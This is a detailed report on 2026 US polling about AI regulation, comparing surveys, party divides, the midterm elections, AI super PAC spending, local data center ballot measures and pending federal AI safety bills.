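These answers don't necessarily contradict the rise in concern. The share of voters who described themselves as cautious or distrustful grew from 8% to 12%, so some of the fear may have turned into wariness. A voter who no longer finds AI frightening can still say they are very concerned when an interviewer asks directly. Only about 2% raised privacy and regulation, which suggests that few people think of rules first when they think of AI. This gives some support to Shaw's view that attitudes to AI regulation were still "fluid".

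### What other pollsters asked

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center came closest to Fox's subject. It asked, once before the Fox poll and once after, whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The firm Noble Predictive Insights asked a similar question, according to the news service The Center Square (2026). Quinnipiac University asked adults whether the government was doing enough, and its trend document, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), gives two years of results. Reuters and the polling company Ipsos asked registered voters about stricter rules, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026).

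The table sets these surveys beside the Fox poll, along with results from Navigator Research and AP-NORC. All dates are in 2026.

| Survey and date | Sponsor | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, May 15–18 | News network | 1,002 registered voters | How urgent is it for the government to address AI regulation? | Urgent 78%, not urgent 22% |
| Annenberg, February 17–March 20 | University center | 1,330 adults | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | Too little 65%, about right 26%, too much 8% |
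| Annenberg, June 16–July 19 | University center | 1,320 adults | The same | Too little 68%, about right 22%, too much 8% |
| Quinnipiac, published March 30 | University | Adults | Is the government doing enough to regulate the use of AI? | No 74%, yes 13% |
| The Center Square, June 1–4 | News service | 2,585 registered voters | Is there too little, too much or about the right amount of government regulation of AI? | Too little 45%, about right 23%, too much 13%, not sure 18% |
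| Quinnipiac, published September 30 | University | Adults | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development? | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 30–October 5 | News agency and polling company | Registered voters | Stricter government regulation of AI | In favor: Democrats 80%, Republicans 61% |
| Navigator Research, October 1–5 | Progressive polling project | Americans | More or less regulation of AI | More 66%, less 12% |
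| AP-NORC, published October 8 | News agency and research center | Adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

Few respondents in any of these surveys wanted less regulation. The highest share answering "too much" or "less" was 13%, in the Center Square poll, which also had the lowest share answering "too little".

Annenberg's two survey waves are the best evidence on whether the events of that spring changed people's minds. The Mythos announcement, the canceled signing ceremony, the pope's encyclical and Trump's order of June 2 all came between the two waves. The share answering "too little" went from 65% to 68%, which is within the margin of error. The 1,241 people interviewed both times moved an average of 3.4 points toward "too little", but the range of uncertainty runs from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 7.1.

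The survey could probably have detected a change in views on regulation if there had been one. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition to nearby data centers rose 12 points between the same two waves. Support for regulation therefore seems to have been high and fairly steady before and after the Fox interviews, and the 78% was probably not a reaction to a single month of bad news.

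Over longer periods, the trend is slightly upward. In Quinnipiac's surveys, the share who said the government was not doing enough rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. Navigator's 66% was six points higher than its December 2025 result. Chance could account for much of each small rise, but it would be a coincidence for them all to go in the same direction by chance.

Quinnipiac's September question also helps check Fox's finding that 80% favored protecting public interests. Both questions mentioned slower progress as a drawback of caution. Quinnipiac's left out "risks to the public", and 86% were still in favor. However, it asked people to support or oppose one proposal, which usually gets more agreement than a choice between two. In a separate Quinnipiac question with four views on what AI companies should do, 30% of adults wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until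 someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The combined 77% is close to Fox's figure.

AP-NORC found a similar order of priorities when it asked people to rate each goal separately. Ortutay and Sanders reported that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer than half about competing with China. Since people didn't have to choose between these goals, this is good evidence that Fox's forced choice did not create the preference for caution.

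Voters are also dissatisfied with what the government has done so far. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% said the Trump administration had not taken the risks of AI seriously enough or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress. According to a Taiwanese report on the poll, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a third of Republicans criticized the administration, and 62% of voters feared that AI could escape control and endanger humanity's future.

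### A wider party gap than Fox found

Other pollsters found less agreement between the parties than Fox did. The table gives the share of each party's supporters who took the more cautious or pro-regulation position.

| Survey | Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, May | Put protecting public interests first | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Navigator Research, October | Want more regulation | 74% | 61% | 13 |
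| The Center Square, June | Too little government regulation | 53% | 37% | 16 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Support stricter regulation | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| Annenberg, June–July | Government has done too little | 80% | 58% | 22 |

The most likely reason is that Fox asked about priorities. A Republican who thinks the government already does about enough could still say that protecting the public matters more than speeding up innovation. That person would count as cautious in the Fox poll but not in Annenberg's, where 31% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose "about the right amount".

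Judging by the other surveys, the party gap on Fox's urgency question was probably also more than six points. Those surveys still support the broader claim that the parties agree, because a majority of Republicans took the pro-regulation side in every one except The Center Square's.

The parties also differ on the pace of AI development. About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC it was too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

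### Why "too little" ranges from 45% to 68%

Annenberg and Noble Predictive Insights asked nearly the same question within weeks of each other, but their results differ by 23 points. With samples of 1,320 and 2,585 people, that gap is too large to be due to chance.

Part of it comes from people who were unsure. In The Center Square's poll, 18% said they were not sure, compared with 1% in Annenberg's. Annenberg probably did not offer "not sure" as a visible answer to this question, since far more people chose it on who should take the lead. Leaving out unsure people makes the two polls easier to compare:

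- The Center Square: 45 / (45 + 23 + 13) ≈ 56%
- Annenberg: 68 / (68 + 22 + 8) ≈ 69%

The gap falls from 23 points to about 14, so the unsure answers account for roughly 9 points. This assumes that unsure people would have split like everyone else if they had to choose, which may not be true. Mike Noble, whose firm ran the poll, said many people had not made up their minds about AI regulation.

Wording may explain some of the remaining 14 points. Annenberg asked what the government "has done", which invites people to grade its performance, while The Center Square reported views on the amount of regulation. Someone who dislikes the Trump administration could say it has done too little without having considered how many rules there should be. But that is probably not the main reason for the difference, because the share saying "too little" was higher in Annenberg's survey among both parties,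 by 27 points among Democrats and 21 among Republicans.

The polls differ most on young people's views. In The Center Square's poll, 37% of those aged 18 to 29 said there was too little regulation, compared with 55% of those over 65. In Annenberg's summer survey the figures were 74% and 70%, no real difference. Fox's May poll is closer to The Center Square's, with older voters more likely than younger ones to call regulation urgent. AP-NORC found the reverse, with people under 30 more concerned than those 60 and over.

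The two polls in which older people wanted more regulation than young people covered registered voters, and the others covered adults. Many young adults aren't registered, and they may be warier of AI than those who are. But this can't explain the whole difference between the polls. If 60% of young adults were registered and 37% of those said "too little", the figure for all young adults would be at most 62%, even if every unregistered one agreed. Annenberg's figure was 74%. The two samples of young people probably differed in some other way too, and young people seem to react more to the wording of questions about AI. Fox's 15-point age gap on urgency is therefore sound for the question Fox asked, but it is weak evidence that older Americans in general want more regulation.

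Quinnipiac's 74% is higher than both because its question asked only whether the government was doing enough, with no "about right" or "too much" option. Someone who mildly wanted more rules would have had to say no, but might have chosen "about the right amount" in Annenberg's survey.

### Polls that look better for AI

AI may be more popular than the figures on regulation suggest. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 46% of Americans were favorable to AI and 45% unfavorable in its October survey, compared with 42% favorable and 51% unfavorable a month earlier. Republicans were favorable by 54% to 39%.

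*Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) described the decline from December to September as dramatic. Part of the October recovery may be due to chance. If Navigator interviewed about 1,000 people each time, a change would have to exceed about 4.4 points to be statistically significant, so the six-point fall in unfavorable views would be significant but the four-point rise in favorable views would not.

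Napolitan News Service (2026) asked registered voters whether programs like ChatGPT were good or bad for America, and its results moved even more:

| Interviews | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 35% | 34% |
| July 2025 | 48% | 28% |
| March 2026 | 39% | 39% |

General opinion of AI has gone up and down while demand for regulation has stayed high, so favorability is a poor guide to what people want the government to do about AI.

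Poll results also depend on whether the question is about AI as a tool or as a force in society. Balara's *How do voters feel about AI?* (2025) reports that in Fox's November 2025 poll, half of voters called AI a good thing in their day-to-day life, but only 37% called it good for society in general. This difference may help explain two results from October 2026 that seem to conflict. Navigator found an even split on AI in general, while ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that a majority viewed its effect on society negatively. People may think of a chatbot that helps them write emails when asked about "AI", but of jobs and schools when asked about "society". Questions about daily life don't always get more favorable answers, though. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives,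 and 34% expected more good.

The most awkward result for supporters of regulation comes from a March question by Napolitan News Service (2026) about regulation itself. It asked registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might let countries like China take the lead. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43%, strict rules for 33%, and 23% were not sure. The cautious side therefore led by ten points, compared with 61 points in Fox's question on priorities.

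The difference comes partly from the "not sure" answers and partly from the mention of China. The question also asked about "strict" rules, which are easier to oppose than rules in general. More people still worried about too little regulation than about too much, and Republicans (48%) were slightly more likely than Democrats (42%) to worry about too little. When people hear a strong argument against regulation, a plurality still seems to support it, but not a majority.

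### How people can like AI and want it regulated

In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy AI users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. The two groups differed much less on regulation, where 63% of heavy users and 71% of nonusers said the government had done too little. That eight-point gap is within the margin of error, given the survey's design effect of 1.67.

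Navigator found the same thing in October. Among frequent AI users, 62% wanted more regulation. Support was slightly lower among people who said they loved the technology, but 57% of them still wanted more regulation.

One reason is that people expect AI to help with some things and harm others. Across its two waves, Annenberg asked about AI's likely effect in 13 areas over the next ten years. Medical research was the only one where more people expected a positive effect than a negative one, by 57% to 16%. For personal privacy and data security, 6% expected a positive effect and 69% a negative one. Someone who hopes for new treatments but worries about the privacy of her medical records has good reason to want both the technology and a law on data. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes the same mix of hope and worry in a September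 poll for The Economist.

People may also feel able to manage their own use of AI but not other people's. In Fox's June poll, 79% of voters were confident that they controlled technology rather than the other way around. But using AI carefully doesn't protect someone from a stranger's cyberattack or an employer's decision to replace staff. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 52% of adults were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. Rules on how companies build and sell AI are one of the few protections against harm by others, so people who are satisfied with the AI they use can want those rules as much as anyone else.

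Conversely, some people who dislike AI apparently also dislike government action. Nonusers were the most pessimistic group in Annenberg's survey, yet 13% of them thought the government had done too much, compared with 6% of heavy users. These groups are small, so the difference may not be exact.

### Independent polls and campaigners' polls

The universities and news organizations in the main table are not campaigning for a particular AI law, though news organizations benefit from striking results. Navigator is a progressive project, so its figures warrant more caution. It found 66% in favor of more regulation, close to Annenberg's 68% and below Quinnipiac's 74%, which suggests that its politics had little effect on the answers to this question.

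Groups that campaign on AI often publish higher numbers. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a compilation by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, cites a poll in which 77% of voters said the government should do more to regulate AI. It also cites a 2023 survey for the AI Policy Institute in which 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves, but only 56% supported a federal agency to regulate AI. Campaigners who lead with the 82% figure can give the impression that support for a new regulator is just as high.

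Even if every entry in a list like this is accurate, the list can mislead because its compiler chooses which polls to include. The safest way to use it is to look up each survey's wording and compare it with the wording used by a pollster that isn't running a campaign. For overall support, the 77% figure is only three points above Quinnipiac's 74%.

The gap between campaigners' polls and independent ones is larger for Republicans. In the Public Citizen compilation, 75% of Republicans wanted the government to do more, compared with 58% to 61% in the Annenberg, Navigator and Reuters/Ipsos surveys. Campaigners have a reason to stress Republican support, because Republicans held the White House and Congress. But their figures are sometimes close to the independent ones. When the AI Policy Institute asked in June about a "formal review process" for AI models, 64% of Republicans supported it, the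 Miami Herald reported.

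## Does AI regulation decide how people vote?

Very few people vote based on AI regulation, as far as anyone can measure. In the same week that 78% of voters told Fox News that AI regulation was urgent, another pollster asked voters to name the biggest issue facing the country, and 2% named AI. Prices dominated the midterm elections in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. AI reached the ballot mostly through data centers, the large buildings of computers that run AI systems, and voters rejected those almost everywhere they could.

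### Urgent, but rarely first

Voters in the Fox poll could have called AI regulation urgent and said the same about ten other problems, because interviewers did not ask them to choose between issues. A ranking question requires that choice, so it measures salience, which is how much an issue matters to voters relative to others.

The polling firm Echelon Insights surveyed 1,008 likely voters on May 14–18, almost exactly when Fox was interviewing. In Puck's *May 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), which reports the results, 33% chose the cost of living as the biggest of 16 issues and 2% chose AI. Another 2% put AI second, for a total of 4%, about the same as taxes or climate change. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% put AI first and 4% again put it in their top two. Even if everyone who put AI first in May also called regulating it urgent, only about one in 40 of the voters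 who called it urgent would have put AI first.

Quinnipiac University's *Trump’s Handling of Economy Hits All-Time Low* (2026) reports a poll from the same five days, in which 31% of registered voters called the economy the most urgent issue and 26% chose preserving democracy. The poll cannot show where AI would have ranked, because interviewers did not include it in the ten issues they read out. Voters could volunteer another issue, and 5% did, so AI could have received at most 5%, though people seldom volunteer an issue that a list leaves out.

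AI looked much more important in March, when Fox News asked voters about each worry separately. The poll found that 66% were extremely or very concerned about AI, compared with 86% for inflation, 81% for healthcare, 80% for gas prices and 73% for unemployment. Inflation led AI by 20 points in that poll, while the cost of living beat AI by about sixteen to one in Echelon's ranking.

Ranking questions can also make an issue look less important than it is. A voter who fears that AI will take her job might choose "jobs and the economy", which was the top issue for 10% in the Echelon survey. An issue that is no one's top concern can still decide a vote if the voter is otherwise undecided and the candidates clearly disagree about it.

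Candidates have some reason to favor regulation. In late September, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported that 71% of voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. But that preference is little evidence of what they would give up to get such a candidate. A Republican may want her party's candidate to support guardrails and still vote for him if he doesn't, because the alternative is a Democrat.

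### Neither party has a clear advantage

In April, Fox found that voters preferred Democrats to Republicans on AI by 51% to 46%, a lead within the margin of error.

Polls in September disagreed about which party had the advantage on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll found voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI. This was the poll's only good news for Republicans. A week later, Rasmussen Reports found a significant Democratic advantage on the issue. Quinnipiac released its poll a week after that, and its analyst, Tim Malloy, said independents were siding with Democrats on subjects from the economy to AI.

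Quinnipiac also found Democrats 12 points ahead in the race for the House, which may explain much of their advantage on AI. People who don't know what either party would do about AI may name the party they like better. This preference can't explain the Times/Siena result, because Democrats were doing well in the rest of that poll. Some voters may have taken "handle AI" to mean helping the industry grow, but this is a guess.

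The issue also does not divide the parties' supporters cleanly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found little polarization over AI, and majorities of both parties in its summer survey thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

Politicians from both parties responded to the same pressure. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had promoted his state as a global center for AI data centers, then paused their construction shortly before the election, according to PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, also turned against projects he called "irresponsible". Abbott lost his race, while Shapiro won. When both candidates in a race oppose data centers, voters who care about the issue have less reason to prefer one over the other.

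Democrats did seem to gain an advantage on data centers. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a 21-point Democratic lead on the issue among battleground voters. Climate Power, an advocacy group, released that poll, and the lead may not extend to AI regulation.

### What voters said in November

Blanton and Balara (2026), in *Fox News Voter Poll*, attribute the Democratic victory to frustration over the economy, inflation, tariffs and the war with Iran. Other surveys of people who voted asked directly about AI or data centers, and the share who said they cared ranged from almost none to a majority.

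*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), a pollster's review of the election, collects several polls. In the NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters said AI and data centers had been crucial to their choice for Congress, and another 33% said the issue had played a major part, for a total of 56%. In the AP Voter Poll, about one in four called AI data centers crucial. CBS News (2026) also found that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most crucial issue.

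These questions have the same weakness as Fox's question about urgency, because voters could call every issue a major factor. In NBC's poll, 90% did so for government corruption, 89% for the cost of living, 74% for the war in Iran and 73% for immigration enforcement. NBC also combined AI with data centers, so it's unclear how many of the 56% had AI regulation in mind.

An experiment by the polling firm TrueDot shows how much a question's format can affect the answers. On October 29 it surveyed 1,952 registered voters and split them randomly in half. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and 33% said yes. TrueDot then asked only those voters how much.

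The 24-point gap is far outside its margin of error of about 4 points. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in a low figure, but it's hard to see how that could have biased the difference between two random halves of the sample. The true share may lie between the two results, because people tend to give an issue some weight when a question assumes it mattered, while a yes-or-no question makes the issue easy to dismiss.

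After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters what had driven their vote. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, said AI came last, at 1%. Yet when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. In May, too, voters strongly supported action on AI but were voting on other issues.

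| Survey, all 2026 | How voters answered | AI or data centers | Top issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, March | Rated each worry | AI: 66% extremely or very concerned | Inflation, 86% |
| NBC News exit poll, November | Rated each factor in their vote | AI and data centers: 56% crucial or major | Government corruption, 90% |
| Echelon Insights, May | Chose the country's biggest issue | AI: 2% | Cost of living, 33% |
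| Echelon Insights, June | Chose the country's biggest issue | AI: 1% | Cost of living, 29% |
| TrueDot, October | Chose the most important issue in their vote | Data centers: 3% | Not given |

AI or data centers scored above 50% whenever voters rated issues separately, and 3% or less whenever they had to pick one.

The libertarian magazine Reason makes the best case that the issue mattered more than these rankings suggest. Its article *It was a data center election after all* (2026) concedes that only 3% of voters in an October NBC poll named AI data centers as the country's top issue, but points out that almost nobody would have done so in 2024. Many voters who named the cost of living may also have been thinking partly of their electricity bills. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also says that anger over data centers helped Democrats.

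Several Democrats who attacked data centers won. Sherrod Brown won Ohio's Senate seat by about five points after running ads that called his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio". In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Abbott after promising to halt approvals for new data centers. But Democrats won the national vote by a wide margin, so some of these candidates might have won whatever they campaigned on.

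Reason also reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggests this was because Republicans had also turned against data centers, which left Democrats with less of a contrast to draw. Another possibility is that Democrats used the ads mostly in difficult races, where they would have done worse anyway.

### Money for and against AI rules

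The AI industry tried to influence the election through super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. These super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Most of the money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and wants federal law to override state AI laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also among its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Both networks supported candidates from both parties.

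The table shows some of the races where AI groups spent money. The figures come from Stan and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). The Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Public First spent about $15 million for Alex Bores; Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him | Bores lost |
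| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | The Alliance for a Better Future spent just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | The Alliance for a Better Future spent $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First spent $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
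| Colorado 8th District | Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First spent $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". The losses in South Carolina, Michigan and Maine fit that claim, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that Republicans lost nearly every competitive race. Most Republicans in close races who had support from either side of the AI fight lost, including Public First's candidate in Alabama. With such a large swing to the Democrats, a Republican's defeat is weak evidence of what voters thought of the AI money behind him.

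A primary is a better test because every candidate belongs to the same party. The largest fight was over Bores, a New York legislator who co-authored the state's RAISE Act, a frontier AI safety law. He lost even though more AI money supported him than opposed him. His loss doesn't show that voters rejected AI regulation, because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

Few other races tested the question. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculated shortly before the election that only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats, which makes a group's win rate overstate its influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say* (White, 2026) shows this effect with Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that uses the same tactic. Fairshake's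 candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

The spending may still affect policy, because legislators could avoid a fight with a group that has millions to spend against them. But it did not persuade many voters to oppose AI rules. In October even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Data centers on the ballot

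Opposition to data centers grew quickly. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that a September 2025 poll by the news site Heatmap found the public evenly split. By the following May, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, 48% of them strongly, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026). Fox found 67% of voters opposed to a local data center in June and 71% in September.

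On November 3, voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centers. Mills counts 40 wins out of 41 for the side that wanted to limit them. Lundry, who built an online tracker for the measures, counts 46 out of 47. In both counts, the only loss was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal for independent reviews and public hearings on large industrial projects.

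Most of the results were lopsided. In Lundry's count, the side favoring restrictions won about 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn the city council's rezoning of 546 acres for a data center, even though the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed.

The ballot wording also mattered. Restrictions averaged 76% when the measure used the words "data center" and 64% when it didn't. Measures that only set up a procedure, such as a citywide vote on big developments, averaged 51%, or 57% without Harwood.

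These towns aren't representative of the country. Measures usually reach a local ballot because residents have organized against a project or officials expect a fight over one, and 260,000 votes is a tiny share of national turnout. But the exit polls suggest opinion elsewhere is similar. CBS found 76% of voters opposed to a data center in their community, including 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans. Most of those Republicans still voted for Republican candidates, so even a strong opinion on data centers usually didn't outweigh party loyalty.

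### Are data centers a stand-in for AI regulation?

Few places let voters decide anything else about AI, so people might vote against a data center because they oppose the technology. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, thinks wider anxiety about AI shaped how people saw data centers, though he warned against dismissing their complaints about electricity and water as irrational. In Buchanan's focus groups, some people wondered whether data centers would expand surveillance. Others called them "soulless" places where "nobody actually works".

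Echelon's June survey comes closest to separating the two issues. Echelon asked voters whether they would support or oppose eight kinds of development in their community, including data centers for two different purposes.

| Development | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon distribution center | 68% | 24% |
| Traditional factory | 67% | 24% |
| Chip manufacturing plant | 49% | 35% |
| Data center for digital services, such as searches and streaming | 35% | 53% |
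| Nuclear power plant | 34% | 57% |
| Data center for AI | 27% | 62% |

Mentioning AI raised opposition to a data center by nine points, but most of the opposition didn't depend on AI, since 53% rejected a data center for searches and streaming. The same voters rated both kinds of data center, so the survey may have understated the effect of AI if people tried to be consistent, or overstated it if seeing the two together drew attention to the difference.

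Voters then read six arguments in favor of data centers, on subjects such as jobs, water use and tax revenue. Opposition fell only to 58% for the AI data center and 48% for the other, which left the gap about the same. Before reading the arguments, 78% had said data centers put too much strain on the local power grid, 74% that they use too much water and 60% that they lower nearby property values. Those objections would still apply if Congress passed strict safety rules for the AI models inside the data centers.

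TrueDot also asked voters what worried them about data centers. Higher electricity bills came first at 23%, ahead of harms from AI and strain on the grid at 15% each, and water use at 13%. Lundry concludes that the election was about affordability, and that data centers were the part of that issue people could see and vote against. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds local control and land use to these concerns.

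Electricity bills may affect opinions of data centers less than people say. In a Harvard survey, 66% expected a data center to raise electricity prices. But when the researchers tested which beliefs were most closely linked to support or opposition, they concluded that a data center's effect on the feel of the place mattered more, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*. One reason could be that so many people expect higher prices, including some who would welcome a data center, that this belief does little to distinguish supporters from opponents. Both concerns are local and have little to do with how companies train or test AI.

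Opposition to data centers is stronger closer to home, which points to the same conclusion. A Stockton University poll that Lundry cites found New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, while 52% opposed them in the state and 65% in their own town. Someone who opposes data centers as a protest against AI should object almost as much to one in another state. But some of the opposition does extend beyond people's own neighborhoods. In August, 51% of Americans called new data centers bad for the country and 20% called them good, according to YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026).

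The best evidence that AI rules can affect opinion on data centers is the 19-point drop in support for a local ban when the AI Policy Institute made mandatory safeguards part of the alternative. That suggests a substantial minority would accept a data center if they trusted the rules around it, though voters may have been thinking of safeguards on water and noise as well as on AI. Politics can also affect opinion. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers* reports that half of adults backed building more data centers nationally, but that support fell when the question presented them as part of Trump's push for AI. That wording added both Trump and AI, so the result doesn't show which of them put people off.

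Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to nearby data centers rose sharply while demand for AI regulation barely changed. If one were mainly a way of expressing the other, they should have risen together.

Data centers therefore look like a mostly separate issue that unease about AI has made worse. The local votes are good evidence that people want a say over what gets built near them, but only weak evidence that they want Congress to regulate AI. Rasmussen Reports' *Data Centers*, from July, found that most voters didn't want a data center near them but also didn't want Congress to get involved.

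## What has government done since the poll?

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no general law on AI safety, and the federal government still tested new models only when their developers agreed. But California's law on frontier AI was in force, and similar laws in New York and Illinois were due to take effect at the start of 2027. None of this can be traced to the Fox poll, which hardly anyone in the debate seems to have used.

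### Who cited the poll

Few, if any, legislators, AI companies or campaign groups appear to have quoted the May results, though people in the debate did cite other polls.

On June 4, a week after Fox published its AI results, a campaign group called the Tech Oversight Project released surveys from the districts of Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The two representatives had drafted a bill that would override some state AI laws. *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reports that wide majorities in both districts opposed weakening protections against catastrophic risk. The title shows that the group wanted this result, but a survey of representatives' own voters about their own bill puts more pressure on them than a national poll that names no bill.

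Public Citizen's April polling memo cited Fox, but it predates the May poll and uses the December 2025 result that 80% of voters wanted to go slow on AI. In November, *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) used the NBC exit poll to argue that the Senate should debate AI in public. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, cited no poll when he asserted in a letter that Americans were "desperately looking to Washington for leadership" on AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026).

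The May poll was of little use in the preemption dispute because both sides could have claimed its 78%. In *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000), the political scientists Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro argue that politicians mostly use polls to find persuasive language for policies they already want. A result that fits both sides' policies doesn't help with that. Politicians may still have learned from the poll that voters are uneasy about AI, but they could have learned the same from a dozen other surveys or from the November elections.

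### Testing stayed voluntary

After a spring debate over how strictly to test frontier models, Trump's June 2 order provided for voluntary reviews, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The order did not adopt the drug-style approval that Hassett had described in May. Three months after the order, senators were still negotiating over whether to let the government block a model's release.

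Whether the order gave the 78% what they wanted depends on what those voters meant. Fox asked only about addressing the subject, and the administration had done that. But in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, which began two weeks after the order, about as many adults as before said the government had done too little.

### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The most developed one in the House began as the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in early June. The draft covered catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, education, research and the workforce, and would have stopped states from regulating AI model development for three years.

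Groups representing industry, labor and civil society all opposed the draft, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Trahan herself said it would have overridden a California law that makes companies publish summaries of their training data. More than 130 organizations, including the service workers' union SEIU and the Consumer Federation of America, asked congressional leaders to reject the draft, Common Dreams (2026) reported. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that a leading House Democrat also undercut the plan, and describes a party split between compromise with Republicans and much more sweeping rules.

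Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks taking comments and then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to a statement on Capitol Releases, the largest developers would have to:

- publish their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they test for and limit dangerous capabilities
- submit to audits by independent third parties
- tell a new Commerce Department official, responsible for AI security, about any critical safety incident

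The new version won over some critics. In remarks published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on auditing AI, called it the strongest AI safety proposal so far and cited its narrower preemption as one reason.

Even the narrower preemption would probably replace much of what the states have done with similar duties enforced by the federal government. Congressman Jay Obernolte's office describes the bill as a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risk, which are the subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

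The Senate worked on a separate bill. *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* (Whitford, 2026) reported that Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, promised on July 30 that she and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, would advance it "immediately" after the August recess. In mid-September they were still negotiating with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and had not published the bill's text.

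*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters account of the bill's terms, which came from Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests. Cruz had already canceled one markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it, because he wanted to deal with child safety first.

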